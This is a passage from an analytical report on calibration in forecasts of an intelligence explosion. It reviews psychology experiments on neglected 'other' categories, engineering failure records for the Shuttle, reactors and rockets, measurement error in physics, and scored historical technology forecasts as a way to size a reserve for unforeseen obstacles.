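The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved two and a half times as much of the missing probability to "other" as the students did, though still less than half of it. Only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* is a later study of the same bias, in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but also did not adjust fully.

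In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure of any kind less likely than people who saw the full one. This result is more worrying for a forecaster, because it suggests that leaving out obstacles lowers the total probability people give to *something* preventing an intelligence explosion. If they only shifted probability from unlisted obstacles to listed ones, such as a chip shortage, the total would stay the same.

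These results do not establish how often cars fail for unlisted reasons. The 46.8% benchmark comes from other students' estimates, not garage records. The groups were inconsistent with each other, so at least one of them was wrong, but the experiment cannot identify which. Perhaps the students with the full tree assigned too much probability to the starting system because they saw it on the page.

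### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. When someone compares hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

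P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The central assumption is the *unpacking principle*. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A category as a whole therefore gets at most as much support as its parts get in total when judged separately, and usually less. Naming the parts of A raises the judged probability of A, and naming the parts of B lowers it.

In their experiment on causes of death, some participants put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the parts separately, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Here the longer description also brought people closer to the truth. In the American mortality figures that Slovic and colleagues used, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, suicide and homicide.

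Tversky and Koehler tested whether people's estimates are too high because they treat the question as a hint, reasoning that nobody would ask about heart attacks unless they were fairly common. They had participants take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit contains no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

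The theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the judgements add up to 100%, because both use the same two amounts of support. This makes the bias hard for a forecaster to notice. Suppose the evidence for an intelligence explosion has a support of 6 and "something prevents it" has a support of 2. The forecaster gives 75% to an explosion and 25% to the alternative, and the arithmetic is perfectly consistent. If somebody then describes the alternative as "diminishing returns, a government ban, a shortage of chips or something else" and its support rises to 4, the probability of an explosion falls to 60%, although no one has learned anything new. (The numbers are invented.)

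### Diagnoses and prognoses

Doctors often have to judge unlisted possibilities, and they have far more experience of this than students have of car repairs. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a list that also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease.

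With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. With the longer list, they gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one. These doctors knew about appendicitis, and the instructions said that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

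The doctors neglected unlisted possibilities less than the students in the car experiment did, giving "none of the above" nearly three quarters of the probability that consistency required. That may be because half the probability is hard to overlook, or because doctors are used to ruling out alternatives, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

In a second test, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164%. Nobody could have forgotten that a man who does not die within a year lives longer, so attention must have been the cause, with each physician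 giving too much weight to the outcome in the question. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case naming a possibility raised the estimates above the true figure. When medical students in Toronto judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%, as support theory predicts.

The wording changed decisions as well as numbers. Other Toronto students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible, but this general warning did not have the same effect as naming the conditions. The proviso "absent defeaters" is the same kind of general warning.

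Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A forecaster can do this for known obstacles, but not for unlisted ones.

### Why "other" gets too little

At least three things could explain why people put too little under "other". Missing causes may not come to mind (*availability*). People may remember a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still there, as when someone counts a corroded ignition cable as a battery problem (*ambiguity*). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (*credibility*). That trust would be quite reasonable, and it is close to the argument that a careful search for alternatives is evidence that few exist.

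*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tried to separate these explanations. The experiments varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, and separately recorded which causes people could think of and which categories they put them in. Availability was a general threat to the accuracy of the estimates, and ambiguity made them less accurate when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the inaccuracy, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree should look like.

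The part of the effect due to ambiguity matters less for forecasts, because a misfiled cause is still counted. An unnamed obstacle could already have some probability within one of Chalmers's broad classes, and a small "other" would then not be a mistake. But misfiling cannot explain why people given shortened trees expected fewer failures in total.

People judge an event to be likely if examples come to mind easily. This tendency, called availability, explains why they both neglect unlisted causes and overestimate listed ones. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses they should worry about. They also describe how the public grew alarmed after molecular biologists publicised remote and hypothetical risks of their own research. Similarly, people may assign too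 much probability to the most discussed obstacles to superintelligence and too little to those that nobody has discussed.

The unpacking principle has exceptions. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming typical members of a category had no effect on its judged probability and that naming untypical ones lowered it. For example, "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" can seem a less likely cause of death than "disease". They suggested that people judge a category by its typical members, so naming untypical ones draws attention away from the members that contribute most. A forecaster who spells out "obstacles" as "a solar storm, a pandemic or something else" might therefore assign them too little probability, and would do better to leave the category unspecified.

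Their result also limits what we can conclude from the other experiments. In the tests with cars, causes of death and the woman with abdominal pain, people gave a separate number to every item. If naming typical members within a single description does nothing, much of the effect may come from asking for separate numbers. The brain-scan experiment is evidence against this, because a mention alone changed the decisions.

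### Choosing a correction

The size of the error depends on how much the experimenters removed, so these findings don't give forecasters a rule for correcting their estimates. The mechanics put about half as much under "other" as they should have, but that doesn't mean a forecaster should double a reserve of 0.1. If the experimenters had cut only mischief from the students' tree, the correct figure for "other" would have been 12.9%, and a student who still wrote 7.8% would have been only five points out. A forecaster doesn't know how many branches are missing, or whether any are.

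The missing branches were also familiar causes, such as starter failure, which every mechanic knows about. These experiments can't include a cause that nobody has thought of, because the experimenter has to know what is missing to score the answers. It seems likely that people who overlook causes they know about will also give too little probability to causes they don't, but that is an extrapolation.

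The format of the question may make the neglect worse in forecasts of superintelligence. Tversky and Koehler found a larger discrepancy between wholes and parts when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The question about cars used the more favourable form, asking for a frequency ("for every 100 times"). An intelligence explosion would be a single event, so forecasters have to judge its probability instead.

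### Unlisted ways of succeeding

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky note in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that unpacking a hypothesis generally raises its judged probability, and unpacking its alternative lowers it. If a forecaster lists a dozen obstacles in detail and describes success only as "an explosion happens anyway", the neglected possibilities are the unlisted ways an explosion could happen, including AI research methods that nobody has invented and ways around obstacles that now look decisive.

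The experiments therefore support a larger reserve only when the forecast describes success in more detail than failure, as in a scenario where AI systems automate one part of research after another. They don't support a larger reserve when the forecast is a long list of things that could go wrong, each with its own probability. A related worry is that splitting a forecast into many steps makes the final probability too low.

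### Forecasts of completion times

A forecast can also go wrong because an unanticipated obstacle delays the outcome. The nearest experimental evidence concerns the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when similar tasks have overrun before. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The students took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

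When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish their own tasks, the students mostly described how the work would go and said little about earlier work. Their optimism disappeared when they were told to connect their past experience with the prediction. Observers predicting someone else's completion time made more use of past experience, but they overestimated how long the task would take. These results only weakly support a general rule that forecasts of the future are too early, because the bias depended on whose task it was. Someone at an AI company who predicts when its own research will be automated resembles the students, and an outside forecaster resembles the observers.

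Theses are also usually delayed by obstacles that anyone could have listed, such as illness or a lost file, so the overruns reflect neglect of known obstacles at least as much as neglect of unknown ones.

Experts make similar mistakes about quantities other than time. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If each range really had a 50% chance and the judgements were independent, all seven would miss once in 128 times. The judgements were probably not independent, because all seven engineers were predicting the same embankment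 and could all have missed because they overlooked the same factor. Similarly, forecasters who share the same list of obstacles may agree with one another and all be wrong because they overlooked the same obstacle.

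## Failure records of engineered systems and what they say about the size of the reserve

Engineers often predict how likely a machine is to fail and then operate it for years, which lets us compare the prediction with what happened. Physicists leave a similar record when they publish a measurement with an error bar and someone later measures the same quantity. Both records include errors whose causes the experts had left out, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how large the reserve should be instead of relying on the kind of judgement that went wrong in the fault-tree experiments.

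### Estimating from a run of successes

The simplest estimator is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It applies to repeated trials that all have the same unknown probability of failure. After n trials with f failures, the probability that the next trial fails is

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from Bayes's theorem if the reasoner starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, so even a long run of successes never brings the estimated failure rate to zero.

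NASA's Space Shuttle made 24 safe flights before Challenger broke apart on the 25th, in January 1986. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one failure and one success to the record, would have put the probability of losing the vehicle on that flight at 1/26, or 3.8%. With the loss included, it gives 2/27, or 7.4%, for the next flight. The calculation doesn't require a list of possible faults, because each safe flight is evidence about unlisted faults as well as listed ones. However, the result depends on the starting assumption. Some statisticians prefer to add half a failure and half a success, which would have given 2% instead of 3.8%.

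### The Shuttle's risk, before and after

At the time of the first Shuttle flights, managers put the probability of losing a vehicle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, and engineers put it closer to 1 in 100, according to a news report on collectSPACE. The formal estimates that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* varied nearly as much. In 1982 one firm used engineering judgement and estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm made more use of data and estimated about 1 in 35. NASA's in-house studies gave 1 in 131 in 1995, and the full-scale ones after 2003 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

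The in-house studies were probabilistic risk assessments, in which analysts list the sequences of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimate a probability for each and combine them. Forecasting an intelligence explosion by going through a list of obstacles is much the same.

After three decades of flights, NASA analysts applied the then-current risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates, in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. Benjamin and colleagues cite its estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. The news report, on an analysis by the Shuttle programme's safety office, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If the figures in the news report are right, the first 24 flights had only about a 7% chance of all returning safely, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated risks are somewhat too high. Hindsight may have inflated them,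 since the analysts knew about both accidents. Even so, by 1986 the rule of succession, which uses no engineering knowledge, would have given a figure closer to 1 in 10 than any estimate from the early 1980s.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the loss of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Just before the 25th flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, and before the 87th it was about three times. These ratios are the closest thing in the Shuttle record to a measured reserve, but they include more than unlisted risks. Engineers already knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they had given both dangers too little probability, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin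 and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and group them with unknown risks. A forecaster who has already corrected for giving listed obstacles too little probability should therefore not add the whole factor of five as a reserve for unlisted ones.

One Shuttle danger could not have appeared on any list of risks in 1981, because it came from a change NASA made in the late 1990s. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Similarly, the people or systems doing AI research could create new obstacles to it.

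### Kinds of failure that have not happened yet

The rule of succession treats all failures alike. A forecaster can estimate the risk from causes that have not yet appeared with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, twelve years before his argument for an intelligence explosion. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague. The Good–Turing method estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of kinds of event not yet observed, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events observed.

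Suppose a factory has recorded 20 pump failures: nine leaks, six software faults, two jammed valves, and three failures whose causes each occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will have a cause not yet in the record is 3/20, or about 15%. This is the share of recorded failures that would have surprised someone who had seen the other 19, because only the three causes that occurred once would be missing from the rest of the record.

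The missing-mass estimate is fragile when there are few events, as with nuclear reactor accidents. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had suffered three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their causes differed, so the estimated missing mass is 3/3, which implies that the next core melt is certain to have a new cause. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from three accidents. The estimate also depends on how one sorts the causes. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not tell from the control room's instruments what was going wrong, and at Chernobyl, the operators took actions that they should not have taken. If both count as operator error, Fukushima is the only accident whose cause has occurred exactly once, and the estimate falls to 1/3.

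The missing mass covers all kinds of failure that have not happened, including those that analysts have already listed. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, count Fukushima as a known risk because analysts had considered that kind of accident before 2011. The estimate is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling on the share of risk that comes from unlisted causes.

### Reactors and completeness uncertainty

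The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of reactors. It estimated that a core would melt once in every 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core melts, or about one in every 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real rate was four times the prediction, and perhaps ten times in the early period, because the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years.

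They also found that the study was roughly right about the risks it covered. The one accident they attribute to a known risk implies a rate of about one in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. The other two accidents had causes the analysts had left out. If forecasts of an intelligence explosion followed a similar pattern, forecasters would be estimating the listed obstacles fairly well but would still be much too confident overall.

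Three accidents are not many, however. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years. The observed rate also depends on counting Fukushima as one accident, which Benjamin and colleagues do because it had one initiating event. Counting its three core melts separately would have made the rate nearly seven times the prediction. The 1975 study was also about American reactors, so including Chernobyl, a Soviet plant of a different design, tests the study against a reactor it did not describe.

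The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for uncertainty due to contributors to risk that are missing from the model. Its guidance distinguishes contributors that analysts know about but leave out, because they have no method for modelling them or expect them to be negligible, from contributors that analysts don't know about. For the known ones, analysts can do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to check whether the missing item could matter. They can't do this for unknown contributors, so the NRC relies on other measures, such as safety margins.

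A safety margin works because engineers can make a pipe thicker than their calculations require. A forecaster has nothing comparable to strengthen, but the people who use the forecast can strengthen their plans. A government given a forecast of 90% can choose a plan that would still work reasonably well if the right figure were 60%.

### Margins for different kinds of system

Space and nuclear safety policies have traditionally let regulators and managers compare a calculated probability of disaster with the permitted limit without adding a margin. NASA does routinely hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, and past cost overruns justify the practice. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Apollo, the Shuttle, the Hubble telescope and the James Webb telescope each cost three to five times the original estimate. They argue that omitting a safety margin amounts to assuming that unknown and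 underappreciated risks are small, and they suggest basing margins on the records of earlier systems.

Each margin is a ratio to the known risk, so a ratio of 4 means that the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times the known risk, and the total is five times. The last column of the table applies the ratios to an invented forecast in which the listed obstacles have a 10% chance of preventing an intelligence explosion. It treats a ratio of 4 as four more independent sets of obstacles, each as likely as the listed set to prevent an explosion, so the probability that nothing prevents one is 0.9⁵.

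| Ratio of added risk to known risk | Kind of system | Model case | Probability that nothing prevents an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or cycles, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Several launchers after 125 flights | 0.90 |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, familiar technology, safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket, first 75 flights | 0.81 |
| About 2 | New technology, with only moderate time pressure or with safety ahead of cost | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights | 0.73 |
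| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 0.59 |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first 75 flights | 0.35 |

Someone who thinks AI companies are racing to build an unfamiliar technology would choose one of the last two rows and get a probability of 0.35 or 0.59. Someone who sees AI research as a continuation of ordinary software engineering might choose the second row and get 0.81. Their probabilities would differ even if they agreed about every listed obstacle.

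Using a ratio also means that when forecasters find more obstacles, their reserve for unlisted ones grows, although a more thorough search should leave fewer unlisted. If a search raises the combined probability of the listed obstacles from 10% to 20%, then at a ratio of 4 the probability of an explosion falls from 0.59 to 0.33, mostly because the reserve has grown. Benjamin and colleagues have a good reason for using a ratio in engineering, because measures against known risks often reduce unknown ones as well. After Columbia, for example, astronauts photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped protect them against micrometeoroid damage. The closest equivalent for superintelligence is that a difficult problem might have more obstacles, both listed and unlisted, which is plausible but doesn't determine the ratio.

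### Failures that engineers go on to fix

New rockets fail often. Across 19 launch systems from around the world, Benjamin and colleagues count 21 failures in 75 early launches (the first five of each system that had flown at least five times), or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems, the rate was about 7%. Cross and Vesely (2018) explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments miss the early failures because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, from which testing and experience have already removed many of the faults.

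Engineers fixed each problem after a failure revealed it. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied in detail, the probability of loss halved about every 40 flights. The Atlas rocket failed in three of its first five launches and then flew nearly 300 more times, with 36 further failures. Most of the unlisted problems therefore only delayed the development of a reliable rocket.

If something unforeseen stopped AI systems from improving themselves, researchers would probably try to find the cause and remove it, as the rocket engineers did. This is a reason to keep the reserve for *blocking* obstacles smaller than the early failure rates suggest. The record is biased, however, because it includes only systems that reached the launch pad and leaves out projects stopped by a problem nobody could solve. The argument is also weaker for a short forecast, because there may not be time for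 a fix.

### Error bars in physics

Unlisted causes also affect measurements in well-understood sciences. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published estimates of physical quantities with later values. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the later values fell outside the 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

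Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found the same problem in a much larger study of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. If the error bars had been right and the errors had followed the usual bell curve, fewer than 5% of these ratios should have exceeded two, and fewer than one in a million should have exceeded five. For the fundamental physical constants, 22% exceeded two and 7.8% exceeded five. Newton's gravitational constant accounts for some of this. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2017), in *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*, report that modern measurements of it scatter about five times as widely as their stated uncertainties imply.

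Bailey shows that slight overconfidence among researchers could not have produced such large disagreements. Even if every error bar should have been somewhat wider, very large errors would be extremely rare, but in the data, doubling the size of a disagreement makes it only about four to eight times rarer. He notes that power grid failures and software errors follow similar curves, and suggests that measurements do too because they are also produced by complex systems of people and equipment. Researchers protect their results well against the problems they expect, but unexpected problems can be of almost any size.

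Some of the causes were very hard to foresee. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, nobody knew that local trains were affecting its measurements. Current leaking from the railway line flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field. In 1996, a German team published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a wrong assumption about one piece of equipment.

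Despite these lessons, Bailey found that error bars on results from after 2000 were no more reliable in most of his groups. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024), which examines about four decades of estimates of how fast the universe is expanding, also rejects the assumption that recent error bars can be trusted more. Specialists in the 1970s were also convinced that they had measured correctly, and later work proved that they had underestimated their errors. Laboratories can improve, though. Among the six national laboratories that had made the most comparisons of standards for quantities such as length and mass, Bailey found that very large disagreements were far rarer. Those laboratories share methods and regularly check their results against one another, which is possible only for quantities that people can measure repeatedly.

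In Henrion and Fischhoff's figures, physicists' 98% intervals are right 86% to 93% of the time, which suggests that a forecaster who is 98% sure of an intelligence explosion has little reason to expect a better record. The comparison is loose, since an interval for a quantity is different from a yes-or-no forecast. But the forecaster probably does worse than the physicists, who can repeat their measurements and check their methods on known quantities.

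### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed an estimator that doesn't need repeated trials of the event in question. They start from the observation that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

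In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability rises to just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The correction lowers very high estimates for the same reason it raises very low ones. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a 95% probability of an intelligence explosion, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability is only 40% if the argument is flawed. The corrected probability is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.84. If the argument had given 50%, the same calculation would give 48%, so the correction makes little difference to someone who was already unsure.

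This also separates unlisted obstacles from flaws in the argument, which the simple reserve combines. Earlier, a reserve of 0.2 lowered a forecast from 0.90 to 0.72 because a blocking obstacle rules out an explosion by definition. A flaw in the argument doesn't rule one out, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the 0.2 were instead the chance of a flaw, and an explosion still had a 40% chance given that flaw, the forecast would be 0.80.

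Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. It left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, which makes his position the closest match to that of a forecaster facing an unlisted obstacle.

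A flaw in a safety argument need not overturn its conclusion. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York estimated a risk of less than two in a billion a year that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the earth. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk. Five years after the collider began operating, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The study had counted the earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year.

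Ord and colleagues use records of error in research and medicine to gauge how likely an argument is to be flawed. One study, after adjusting for how closely different journals are scrutinised, estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers deserve retraction, which is a lower bound on the share with serious flaws. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, although many were only rounding or copying mistakes.

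### Choosing a comparison when there have been no trials

Nobody has ever run a trial of an intelligence explosion, so the rule of succession gives a failure probability of 1/2, the value it assumes before any data, and the Good–Turing estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. The Shuttle and reactor ratios come from systems whose designs stayed fairly stable over many flights or years, so engineers could learn what their assessments had missed. An intelligence explosion would change the systems that produced it at every generation, so even a successful first step would be little evidence that the tenth would succeed.

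A forecaster can still borrow a failure rate from other cases, but must first decide which cases are similar enough. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, and the choice of cases has a large effect on the answer. If the forecaster with the 95% argument and the 40% fallback takes the probability of a flaw from retractions, the result is at least 0.94. It is 0.89 with the 11% error rate for published statistics, and 0.80 with the 28% failure rate of early rocket launches. The most similar cases would be past arguments about technologies that did not yet exist. Those arguments usually had no experiments to support them, so their failure rate is likely to be higher than that of published biomedical papers.

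The same choice arises over what counts as a trial. A sceptic might list ten earlier technologies that people used to build better versions of the same technology, such as machine tools and computers, and point out that none caused runaway growth in its own capabilities. The rule of succession would then give a probability of 1/12 that the next one will. A proponent could answer that people did most of the design work in all ten cases, so none was a trial of machines designing their own successors. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2. The two disagree about whether human designers are what kept the earlier technologies from running away, and the rule cannot settle that because it applies only to cases already judged to be alike.

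## Technology forecasts and the barriers nobody foresaw

Engineers estimated the risks of rockets and reactors they had already designed. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so forecasts of it most resemble old forecasts of inventions that nobody had made. Researchers have checked several collections of these old forecasts to see which came true.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

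The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers in business, and their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication came true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright argues that long-term forecasts about computers and communications were easier because both were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967.

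Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen. His evidence is the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have put the first hundred higher.

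If Kahn and Wiener's average confidence was 92%, they would have needed a reserve of about half to reach the true figure of 45%, since 0.92 × 0.49 = 0.45. For computing and communication, a reserve of 13% would have been enough. Both reserves overstate the allowance needed for unlisted obstacles, because they also cover obstacles that Kahn and Wiener knew about but underrated. Some of the misses had nothing to do with technical obstacles. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

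The 45% figure is rough, because many of the forecasts were vague and the judges differed greatly over how many had come true. "Not Yet" ratings also counted as misses, so an innovation that was a few years late scored the same as an impossible one. The futurist Andy Hines reviewed the same hundred forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

### How the scoring rule changes the hit rate

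Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and failed if it happened in 1995 or never happened.

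In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, a member of that team, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more in a range of fields. She took them from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book, and could establish what had happened for only 57% of the usable forecasts. Nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, were much more lenient about timing. They collected 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a thriller, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess them. They counted a forecast as true if any technologically developed country had tested a working prototype, put the system on sale or used it experimentally.

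| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, including 128 on technology | Event close to the predicted date | 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

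The strict rule about dates probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%, but not all of it. Mullins used the strict rule and found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead were right about as often as ten-year ones (36% against 34%). Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned her study, had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the forecasts in them may have been better than average. Forecasters who extrapolated measured trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for panels of experts.

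Kott and Perconti's figure is probably too high for a different reason. They left out statements that were too vague to assess, and they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of the study. They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source said that a technology might be available if research in some area went well, they scored it as saying that the technology would be available. This makes their hit rate more impressive, since the forecasters had claimed less, but it also removed the most useful evidence for this report. The caveats listed possible obstacles, and without them a reader can't tell whether the failed forecasts failed for the reasons the forecasters had given.

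Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record that could guide grant-making and concluded that there was little to learn from the existing ones. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. There is also usually no simpler method to compare the forecasts with, so an observer can't tell a good forecaster from one who chose easy questions.

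Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. The blogger Dan Luu graded Kurzweil independently and put the figure at 7%, although the two may not have scored the same predictions.

Forecasts about computing and information did better in all three studies that compared them with other technologies. Kott and Perconti's averages were 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones, and they call the cause of the difference "far from obvious". Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This comparison covers only events that happened, so it leaves out all forecasts of events that an obstacle prevented and can't show that unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen help balance out.

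### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Forecasters of energy costs erred in the other direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from models that extrapolate past costs, either over time or as total production grows.

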